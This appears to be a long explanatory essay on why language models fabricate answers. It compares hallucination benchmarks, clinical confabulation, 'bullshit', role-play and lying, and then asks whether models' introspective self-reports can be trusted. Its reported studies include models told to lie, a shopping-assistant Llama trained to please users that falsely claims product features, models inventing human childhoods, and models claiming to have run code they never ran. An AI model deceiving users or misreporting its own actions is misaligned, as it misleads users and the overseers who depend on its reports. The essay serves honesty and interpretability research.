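A model can also show its uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that lets models do this. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs a point, and declining scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

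rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model guesses, because it covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

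A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on the test, yet its published results imply a guessing rate of about 57%. Per 100 questions, the figures work out roughly like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

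Fable's guessing rate is about 14 times Argon's. The gap is smaller among full answers, where about 13% of Fable's are wrong, against 4% of Argon's. Fable also answers many more questions correctly. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The rate does not measure calibration, because the formula ignores the model's stated confidence. A model that attached an accurate "30% sure" to each guess could get the same rate as one that presented every guess as certain. A model that declined every question would get 0%, the best possible score.

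Still, nearly all the answers Argon gives are right, which suggests that its choice to answer is informative. The results don't show how many of the other 50 questions it could have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that, on an earlier version of the test, Argon answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its caution may therefore have led it to decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

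The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on that earlier version, before Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones. Comparisons within one version are safer. On the earlier version, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a model can guess less often and still answer as many questions correctly.

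Reasoning effort may matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer finds more candidate answers and is then more willing to offer one.

### Kopelman's types in a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, found that reasoning had a much larger effect. It tested a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions with its written reasoning turned on and off.

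| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 69% | 0% |
| Answered correctly | 3% | 17% |

With reasoning on, the paper classed 66% of the responses as confabulations. It borrowed Michael Kopelman's two types and labelled 29% of all responses spontaneous and 37% provoked. To sort them, it used three measurements as stand-ins for clinical features:

- the entropy of the model's tokens, for how confidently it delivers an answer
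- the amount of elaboration, for how much of a story it builds around the answer
- the gap between the confidence it reports and its actual confidence, for a failure to monitor itself

The sorting matched a person's labels fairly well on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This agreement supports the sorting but not the comparison with patients, since token entropy can be low because a phrase is common, and a long answer may only reflect a model's training to explain itself.

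The label "spontaneous" is also misleading. Every answer followed a trivia question, so by the clinical standard all the confabulations were provoked. The paper in effect distinguishes long, confident fabrications from short ones.

The study is also small, with 200 responses from a single model with only 1.5 billion weights. But it clearly shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the model also went from mostly refusing to mostly fabricating.

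### False answers written by a person

If detectors respond to something specific to models, they might miss false answers from a person who doesn't know the right ones. Marín (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* with 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, which one non-expert answered from memory. For example, when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person might say that it repairs misfolded proteins rather than cuts DNA.

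The main detectors had no access to anyone's confidence. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close each answer was to the question. A detector succeeded if it placed the true answer closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Who wrote the false answers | Detectors' success rate |
|---|---|
| The non-expert | 69–78% |
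| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering the same questions falsely on request | 73–76% |
| ChatGPT, for an older benchmark called HaluEval | 88–97% |

The detectors caught many of the person's false answers and did about as well on Claude's. Another kind of detector, which judges whether one text follows from another, succeeded on only 57.5% of the person's answers.

Marín's measurements show that HaluEval's false answers differ much more from the true ones, which is a likely reason detectors do better on it. Marín suspects instead that a model leaves traces in its writing when told to produce a falsehood. That seems less likely, because Claude was given the same kind of instruction and its answers were about as hard to catch as the person's.

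These success rates probably overstate how well the detectors work in ordinary use, where nobody supplies the true answer for comparison. Such methods can also do worse than chance on popular myths. On a set of 817 common misconceptions, the detector that checks whether one text follows from another scored 0.31, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rank the myth above the true answer. The true answers were often longer and more cautious than the false ones.

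One person wrote all the answers, so another writer's falsehoods might be easier or harder to detect. The detectors used only the text, so the test also can't show whether a person's confidence reveals a falsehood.

### How sure confabulating patients are

If model fabrications work like clinical confabulations, models should be about as confident in them as in their right answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that models' answers to the same question usually varied more when they were wrong than when they were right. The models they tested therefore don't fit this prediction, if agreement between answers is used to measure confidence.

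But agreement between a model's answers is a poor analogue for a patient's feeling of certainty. The model produces each of its ten answers in a separate run, without access to the other nine. A patient with severe amnesia might say on Monday that she spent Sunday at the office, then forget this and say on Tuesday, with full conviction, that she spent it at her sister's. A doctor with notes from both days could see that she has no settled memory of Sunday, but she would be unaware of it. A model's fabrication can therefore vary between runs and still resemble a confabulation.

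It is more useful to compare what speakers do when they can express doubt. The woman in Bern held to her false belief even when people corrected her. But for most of the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues found, the models admitted uncertainty at least once when given the option of saying "I don't know". In those cases, the models behaved more like a student who guesses because the exam requires an answer.

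The admissions may not reflect real doubt, though, since a model may say "I don't know" just because an instruction mentions it. Kim and colleagues labeled only questions that a model had first got wrong, so the labels don't show how often it would withhold a right answer under the same instruction.

The closest match to a patient's certainty is a false answer that a model gives repeatedly even though it is free to decline. Such answers made up at most 4% of the errors in the two models that Kim and colleagues tested, a figure that also includes questions to which a model gave various wrong answers. Argon's two wrong answers per 100 questions might also be of this kind, since it could have declined, but the test doesn't show whether it would repeat them.

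## Can something confabulate without believing what it says?

One objection to calling a model's fabrications "confabulations" doesn't depend on any experiment:

1. People confabulate only if they sincerely believe what they say.
2. They do it because their memory has gone wrong.
3. A language model has no beliefs, and its memory works as designed.
4. So the word misdescribes what a model does.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise that confabulation needs a faulty memory is the easiest to challenge.

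### Confabulation in healthy people

Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose one of four pairs of nylon stockings as part of a consumer survey. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. Asked to explain their choice, they named qualities such as softness or colour and didn't mention the position.

*Stranger than Fiction*, an essay by the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, treats these answers as confabulations, although nobody in the study had a damaged memory. The essay defines everyday confabulation by how a claim relates to the evidence for it. A person confabulates if she doesn't know the main causes of her choice and gives an explanation that isn't based on them. Often she also forms another unsupported belief, for example that the stockings she chose were brighter than the rest.

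This definition covers explanations of choices and attitudes, but not dates or references. The essay also cites a broader definition, under which people confabulate when they answer a question with an unsubstantiated claim because they lack the relevant information. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper fits that definition, setting aside whether the model believed it. The premise about memory is therefore false unless we restrict the word "confabulation" to patients.

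Models still differ from patients in that nothing has to break for a model to fabricate. The woman in Bern had lost an ability that she had before her artery burst, while a model's fabrications come from the same token-by-token process as its true answers. In this respect a model is more like the people who chose stockings, who never had access to the cause of their choice. The contrast with patients is weaker for models that have learned to decline, because they have a safeguard that can fail, as it did when a famous name suppressed Haiku's refusal.

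### What counts as believing

Bortolotti's definition still requires sincerity. Someone who reports what she knows to be untrue or ill-grounded is lying, whereas someone who confabulates is unaware that she doesn't know. The objection therefore depends on whether a model can believe anything.

If belief requires consciousness, the objection succeeds against any model that isn't conscious. On a functional view, a state counts as a belief if it produces the same answer to differently worded questions, persists when the speaker has nothing to gain from it, and shapes what the speaker says and does next. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough, but researchers can at least test whether a model has such states.

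*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by first putting a model under pressure to say something false, then asking about the same claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, it adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. Under this benchmark, a model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief it shows in the neutral answers. The benchmark also allows for a model having no belief about a claim. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples, some of which test whether a model stands by a falsehood it produced earlier.

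By a test like this, only some fabrications are sincere. A model that gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded believes it in the functional sense. LLaMA 2 gave a different account of the protein stard10 each time, so it had no lasting belief about it. It might still treat one of those accounts as true for the rest of a conversation, as Henry did with his four-month marriage. That belief would be very short-lived, but the beliefs of a patient who tells a new story every morning may not last any longer.

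Lacking a contrary belief would distinguish a confabulator from a liar, but not from someone who doesn't care what is true, so it isn't enough to show that a model is confabulating.

### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced with indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. In 2024, Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense.

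The best case for the word "confabulation" starts from training. Pretraining rewards a model for likely text, whether or not it is true, so the same process produces both true and false answers. This explanation requires neither a faulty memory nor a sincere belief. Routledge (2025) replies in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

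A more practical difficulty is that a model's indifference to truth comes in degrees, and training can change it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure it by comparing what a model claims with its "internal belief", the probability it gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question:

*r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *μ*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and *μ*₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The spread of its beliefs (their standard deviation) is *σ*, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1:

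| What the model claims | *r* | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two likely statements are true, the others false | 1 | 0 | Sincere |
| The two unlikely statements are true, the others false | −1 | 0 | Lying |
| One of each kind is true, the others false | 0 | 1 | Bullshit |

An honest mistake counts as sincere because the claim matches a mistaken belief. The index describes a set of claims, so it can't classify a single false sentence.

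Liang and colleagues tested Llama models as shopping assistants. The model had private information about the cheapest product, which said that the product had the feature the user wanted, said that it didn't, or left the matter open. The team compared each model with a version trained to satisfy users:

| What Llama 3 8B did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the feature when the information left it open | 20.9% | 84.5% |
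| Said the feature was unknown when the information left it open | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Claimed the feature when the information ruled it out | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs seemed to change less than its willingness to report them, so "bullshit" describes the trained version well. Before this training, the model's claims had usually followed its information. The word could still apply to that earlier version, since a bullshitter may often be right without caring about the truth. But if "bullshit" covers every answer, it doesn't help predict which ones will be false.

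### Role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays a character. The model has no beliefs of its own, so it can't literally make an honest mistake or tell a lie, but it can play a character who does. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might play a helpful, knowledgeable person from 2018 and name France, that year's winner, as the current champion.

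Shanahan and colleagues also explain how to distinguish kinds of falsehood by behaviour alone. When someone regenerates a model's answers, they will vary widely if the model is making something up, but stay much the same if it is playing an honest character with wrong information. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but its lies will change depending on what each listener knows. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age, so someone who played both buyers would notice the deception.

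The role-play account mostly restates the other accounts, because a character can confabulate, bullshit or lie. But it adds one prediction, that the falsehoods should change when the character changes. The argument is mainly about models that have only been pretrained, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it applies after further training.

### Lying

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary errors with false answers that a model gave when told to lie. The paper mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had to lie about the capital of Australia, its intermediate layers already favoured "Sydney" or "Melbourne" as it processed the formatting markers before its reply. Switching off parts of the network at those markers often made it tell the truth.

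The model has 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to later text. The team chose questions that the model rarely got wrong but almost always lied about when instructed to. Switching off 12 heads reduced its false answers to about the rate of its ordinary errors. Lying therefore seems to need something that an unknowing error doesn't. Some of these heads may only pass on the instruction to lie, although switching off such heads also reduced deception in longer conversations.

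These experiments show more about stating a known falsehood than about intending to deceive, because a user who asks for a lie isn't fooled by it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceiver may have no more deceptive intent than an actor. It also finds that larger, newer models generally consider most of MASK's scenarios unconvincing, so these models may treat the scenarios as fiction.

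### What each account predicts

Suppose a model with no documents to read says that the lighthouse opened in 1874, when the true date is 1871. The accounts predict different things:

| | Confabulation | Bullshit | Role-play | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal signals | Nothing marks 1874 as wrong | Any sign of the right date has little effect on the answer | They reflect the character | They favour 1871 |
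| Same question in a new conversation | 1874, or another date stated just as firmly | Any date that sounds right | Depends on the character | 1871, if there is no longer a reason to lie |
| Reward for admitting ignorance | Little change | More admissions, whether or not the model knows | Changes if the character does | The model may feign ignorance |
| Correction by the user | The model defends 1874 | The model says whatever the user will like | The model reacts as the character would | The model defends 1874 while the lie still pays |

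The best evidence so far concerns incentives. Kim and colleagues found that models expressed doubt about most of their persistent errors once they could answer "I don't know", so those errors fit confabulation poorly. The few that remained fit it better, though the study didn't test whether the models would defend them.

Lying is a poor explanation for most invented references. A model that made up the Schleider article had no true version to hide, so it could only have lied about whether it knew of such an article. The internal signals that mark a name as unfamiliar make such a lie possible, but they don't show that a model uses them to deceive anyone.

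### An invented childhood

Models also invent pasts for themselves. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) gave a reasoning model prepared messages in which a user shares a personal experience and asks it to respond in kind. The model claimed a human past on about 40% of its turns, inventing pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood. Chen calls this both "self-confabulation" and deception, but it can't be both in the clinical sense of confabulation, because a confabulating patient doesn't intend to deceive. Chen argues that a model has no past, so any past it claims must be invented. This shows that the claims are false, but not that the model intends to deceive.

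The model's fabrications about its own past are closer in subject matter to clinical confabulation than most AI fabrications are, since patients mostly confabulate about their own lives. But the model responds to instructions very differently from patients. Telling it that it had no past cut the rate of these fabrications from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated rule didn't have this effect. When people told the woman in Bern that her children were adults, she just got upset. An instruction can change what a model says without changing what it believes, so the result doesn't rule out belief, but it makes a firm belief unlikely.

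A liar or a bullshitter might follow the instruction too. The model's written reasoning contained an invented past about as often as its replies did (39% and 36%), which is some evidence against lying. A lying model might have acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no childhood, although models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Bullshit is harder to rule out, because claiming to share a user's experience is likely to please the user.

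Role-play explains more of the details. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three models that tracks how closely each model keeps to its usual character, a helpful AI assistant. They gave Qwen 3 32B the role of an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when they steered it away from the assistant character, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a software debugger, it called itself "Alex Carter" and claimed more than ten years of experience.

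Lu and colleagues also found that emotionally vulnerable messages moved models away from the assistant character without steering. The personal stories in Chen's experiment may have done the same. This would fit the result of Chen's first attempt, where the messages encouraged the model to let the user depend on it rather than to trade stories, and the model almost never invented a past. A direct test would be to hold the activations within the assistant's normal range, as Lu and colleagues did to reduce harmful replies, and see whether the invented childhoods disappear.

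Chen argues against role-play as an explanation because the model still invented a past on 22% of turns when its instructions described only a plain assistant. This shows that the model wasn't just obeying an assigned role. But role-play in Shanahan and colleagues' sense doesn't require an assigned role, because a user can draw out a new character without meaning to.

What a model says about itself also depends on the type of text it is writing. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a model was asked to write diary entries as itself, and 24 of 25 described a human life, with walks by a river or waking to birdsong. Even when asked to write as a fictional AI, it described an AI's life in only 12 of 25 entries. This could be because people wrote the diaries in its training data. The paper accepts that explanation and concludes that "I" refers to whatever speaker the context makes likely, rather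 than to the model. If so, a model that invents a childhood is saying what a person in that conversation would probably say, not reporting a false memory.

So role-play is the best of these explanations for invented autobiography, and confabulation is a poor one. The behaviour can still do harm, because an actor's audience knows that the story is fiction, but a user who has just described something painful may not. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described both situations. One said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but her replies still moved him deeply. Another user's companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful patterns in chatbot conversations, looks for phrases such as "when I was younger" and counts an invented life story as a fault whatever its cause.

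## Can a model's reports about itself be trusted?

A language model's story about its own childhood is easy to dismiss because it can't have had one. Its account of how it reached an answer is harder to judge because the account might be true. People often give such accounts too, and in experiments they have sincerely given false ones.

### People who misreport their reasons

In the stocking study, 40% of people chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked whether the position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it. Their review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes several similar experiments. In one, students memorised word pairs and later had to name a detergent. Memorising "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across all the word pairs, such hints raised the share of intended answers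 from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

Ben Newell and David Shanks have objected that the stocking study proves less than it seems to. People looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair may have seemed best when they chose it. If so, someone who praised its softness was reporting a real impression.

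Nisbett and Nancy Bellows avoided this problem by measuring what influenced people's judgements. Participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied certain details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at an interview. They judged the applicant and said how much each detail had affected them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much such details would affect someone. The participants' reports closely matched these guesses, but for most judgements they hardly matched the real effects. Both the reports and the guesses were accurate for one judgement, the applicant's intelligence. The participants seem to have relied on common beliefs about what influences people, which are sometimes right.

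Split-brain patients make the same kind of mistake in a more extreme form. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy, so each half sees only one side of the visual field. Usually only the left half can speak. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The half that could speak had not seen the snow, but P.S. explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

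In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues produced a similar error in healthy people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, or at most 26% if we count everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. Some people justified their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

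### How Claude explained a sum

Anthropic's researchers found a comparable mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 36 + 59 and traced the features that led to its answer, 95. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

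Most people would guess that someone had done the sum this way. Haiku learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it had to develop its own method of adding to predict the next token. Ordinary training does nothing to make the explanation match the method. Haiku might also have used steps that the tracing missed, but the researchers found no sign of the carried 1.

### What a self-report has to add

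Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds if they can know things about their minds that an outsider can't work out from the same evidence. The job application study is a test of privileged access, and its participants failed even when their reports were accurate.

The same comparison is useful for models. Singh and colleagues applied it to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had used a probe to sort a Llama model's activations into two categories as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Others described wrongdoing. The model then saw examples with their categories and predicted the categories of new sentences well. But the probe's categories largely followed whether a sentence described wrongdoing, so the model could get them right just by understanding the sentences. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled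 labels, which removed this link, the model did little better than always guessing the more common category.

The evidence that models can predict their own behaviour is better. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own answers better than a second model that had the same information about those answers. However, Binder's team trained the models for this task, and a model could succeed by working out its answer internally. A person can likewise predict which dessert she would order by imagining the menu, without knowing why she prefers it.

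### Injecting a concept

To test a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey made sure of this by creating the state artificially, a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about bread, and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, is a direction that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
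3. As the model reads the question and answers it, add the direction to its activations *h* at one layer. The number *α* sets the strength:

   *h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

4. Ask the same question without injecting anything, to see how often the model claims to detect a thought that isn't there.

Lindsey counts an answer as introspection only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** The report must be true. Haiku's account of its sum fails here.
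- **Grounding:** The report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it may only be repeating something from its training.
- **Internality:** The model must not work out its state from its own words. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread could conclude that something is pushing it towards bread, but so could anyone reading the conversation.
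- **Metacognitive representation:** The model must register the state as a state of its own before reporting it. An urge to say "bread" could produce the sentence "I'm thinking about bread" without the model having recognised anything about itself.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. An answer counted only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept. In 100 trials with nothing injected, neither model claimed to detect anything.

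This is good evidence of grounding and internality, because the text was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected something. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show the fourth criterion. The models also failed about 80% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey adds that nothing in training or ordinary use resembles an injection, so it is unclear how the results apply to normal conversations.

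The prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, the share of "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% under injection. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

### Does injection just make models say yes?

Lindsey tested whether injection made Claude more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Injection did not make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions to which the answer was no.

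A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed the same check. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" before it turns them into probabilities. Without an injection, "no" led by 3.96 points. A strong injection at the earliest layer moved the scores 3.19 points towards "yes" when the question was about injected thoughts, and 3.22 points when it was about something unrelated, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", the researchers could have reported that it detected 97% of these injections, even though the shift towards "yes" was not specific to questions about injected thoughts.

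The same model did much better when a general preference for "yes" couldn't help. Hahami and colleagues gave it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This worked only for injections in the first few layers, where activations still closely reflect the words of the text, so the injection may have affected later layers much as an odd word in the sentence would. If so, finding the sentence was closer to reading than to introspection.

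A similar test in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation less likely, at least for the models tested. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten words and asked three small models to name its position or answer "none". The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average. When the researchers put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked it out, so they weren't just detecting an odd word. But the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, and the models also named positions when nothing had been injected. With one set of labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

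### Noticing something and calling it an apple

A model may detect an injected thought but fail to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

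Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of these guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when someone simply asks it to name a word. It seems to have detected something unusual and then filled in a typical word.

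Two further experiments suggest that detecting a thought and naming it are separate processes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it still detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Its correct guesses seem to depend partly on the injection pushing it to talk about the concept as it writes. Correct guesses also came later in the answer, after up to 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong ones.

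Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation. It also resembles provoked confabulation, because the models were asked what the thought was about and often gave an answer instead of saying they couldn't tell.

Even the detection is less specific than it looks. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. When it was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, 16% of its coherent answers were yes. It detected real injections more often than it made these errors, so they don't explain the whole result, but some of its correct answers were probably luck.

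### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect injections in particular or anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi." In one version of the test, the model could choose only between an injected thought and nothing. In another, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt.

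The rates at which two of the models reported an injection were:

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 35.8% |
| Pushed the concept through the prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% |
| Neither | 0% | 19.6% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the influence came from the prompt as when there really was one. Llama reported injections at nearly the same rate in both cases.

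This is a source misattribution. The model detects an influence from the text but attributes it to tampering with its activations. The mistake is understandable if the only other option is that nothing happened. But models also failed to distinguish the two causes reliably when they could name the prompt as the cause, even though the sentence about sushi was in the context. As in the word-pair tests, they didn't make proper use of a record they could have checked.

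Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that models monitor their own states in the way the word "introspection" suggests. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, and it would often be right without any understanding of its own state.

Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Both sides could accept that a model sometimes detects an internal change, and that this doesn't make its reports of what changed or why reliable. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey studied, because outsiders can't alter their activations. Those models, or the more capable ones of late 2026, might be better at telling the causes apart.

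### Signals that never reach the answer

Models can also fail to report a change that is clear in their activations. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into the first part of a conversation with a Qwen model, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model almost always answered that nothing had happened. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

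The researchers then estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In some conditions, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The intermediate layers also contained information about which of nine concepts had been injected. In the best condition, the researchers could identify "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

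Adding a document that explained how a model could detect an injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. But a similar document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A few paragraphs of background reading can therefore change whether a model reports or denies the same kind of internal change.

Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their two models. Even when the models denied detecting an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than when there was no injection.

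Zou and colleagues found attention heads that may help explain these denials. In each of their models, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" help select the position it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal state, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even when the router heads still carried information about it.

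In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found partly separate mechanisms for detecting a concept and identifying it. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, Macar's team traced the default answer of "no" to a group of features that evidence of an injection can switch off. Familiar names switch off Haiku's default refusal in much the same way. Macar's team also improved detection by about 50% by removing directions linked to refusal. Post-training may therefore teach models to deny internal changes they could otherwise report. However, the same study found that models detect injections best in the assistant role, which also comes from post-training.

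A model's denial is therefore weak evidence too. Its activations may contain a strong signal that something has changed even when the model reports noticing nothing strange.

### Which self-reports to believe

Some kinds of self-report deserve more trust than others, mainly because they are easier to check:

| What the model reports | How far to believe it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Fairly far, if it has a good record on similar questions | Scored answers that show the model is usually right when confident and unsure when wrong |
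| What it did | Only as far as the record confirms | Logs of tool use, files and earlier messages |
| Why it did something | As a hypothesis | A change in the supposed reason changes the decision, and an outsider couldn't have guessed the reason as well |
| What is happening inside it | Very little without a measurement | A known internal change alters the report, while similar changes to the text don't |

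We can test a model's claim to know a fact, such as the capital of Australia, by asking it for the answer, and we can repeat the test with many similar questions. Such claims can be useful even if they don't come from introspection. On one hard factual test, Gemini 4 Argon is nearly always right when it chooses to answer, which is a good reason to take its answers seriously on questions of that kind. That record may not carry over to other subjects.

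A model's claims about its past actions, such as having run a program, can be checked against a log. In simple tests, models can often report correctly whether an answer came from a document or from their training. But they also claim to have run code that they never ran, and they can accept words that someone else put in their replies as their own. If the log and the model's report disagree, the log should take precedence. If there is no log, the claim needs another check, such as running the program again.

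Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. Someone can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it approves the loan, income mattered, but the model might only have made a good guess about what matters in such decisions.

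Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ruled out this kind of guess in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a Qwen model to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character's choices depended on five attributes, such as noise and price, which were weighted at random so that the model couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The model saw only the correct choices, not the weights.

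The researchers then asked the model to state each character's weights and compared them with the weights implied by its choices:

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Match between its choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between its reports and its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

A value of 1 would be a perfect match. The model made good choices long before it could report what they were based on, and nobody had trained it to report this.

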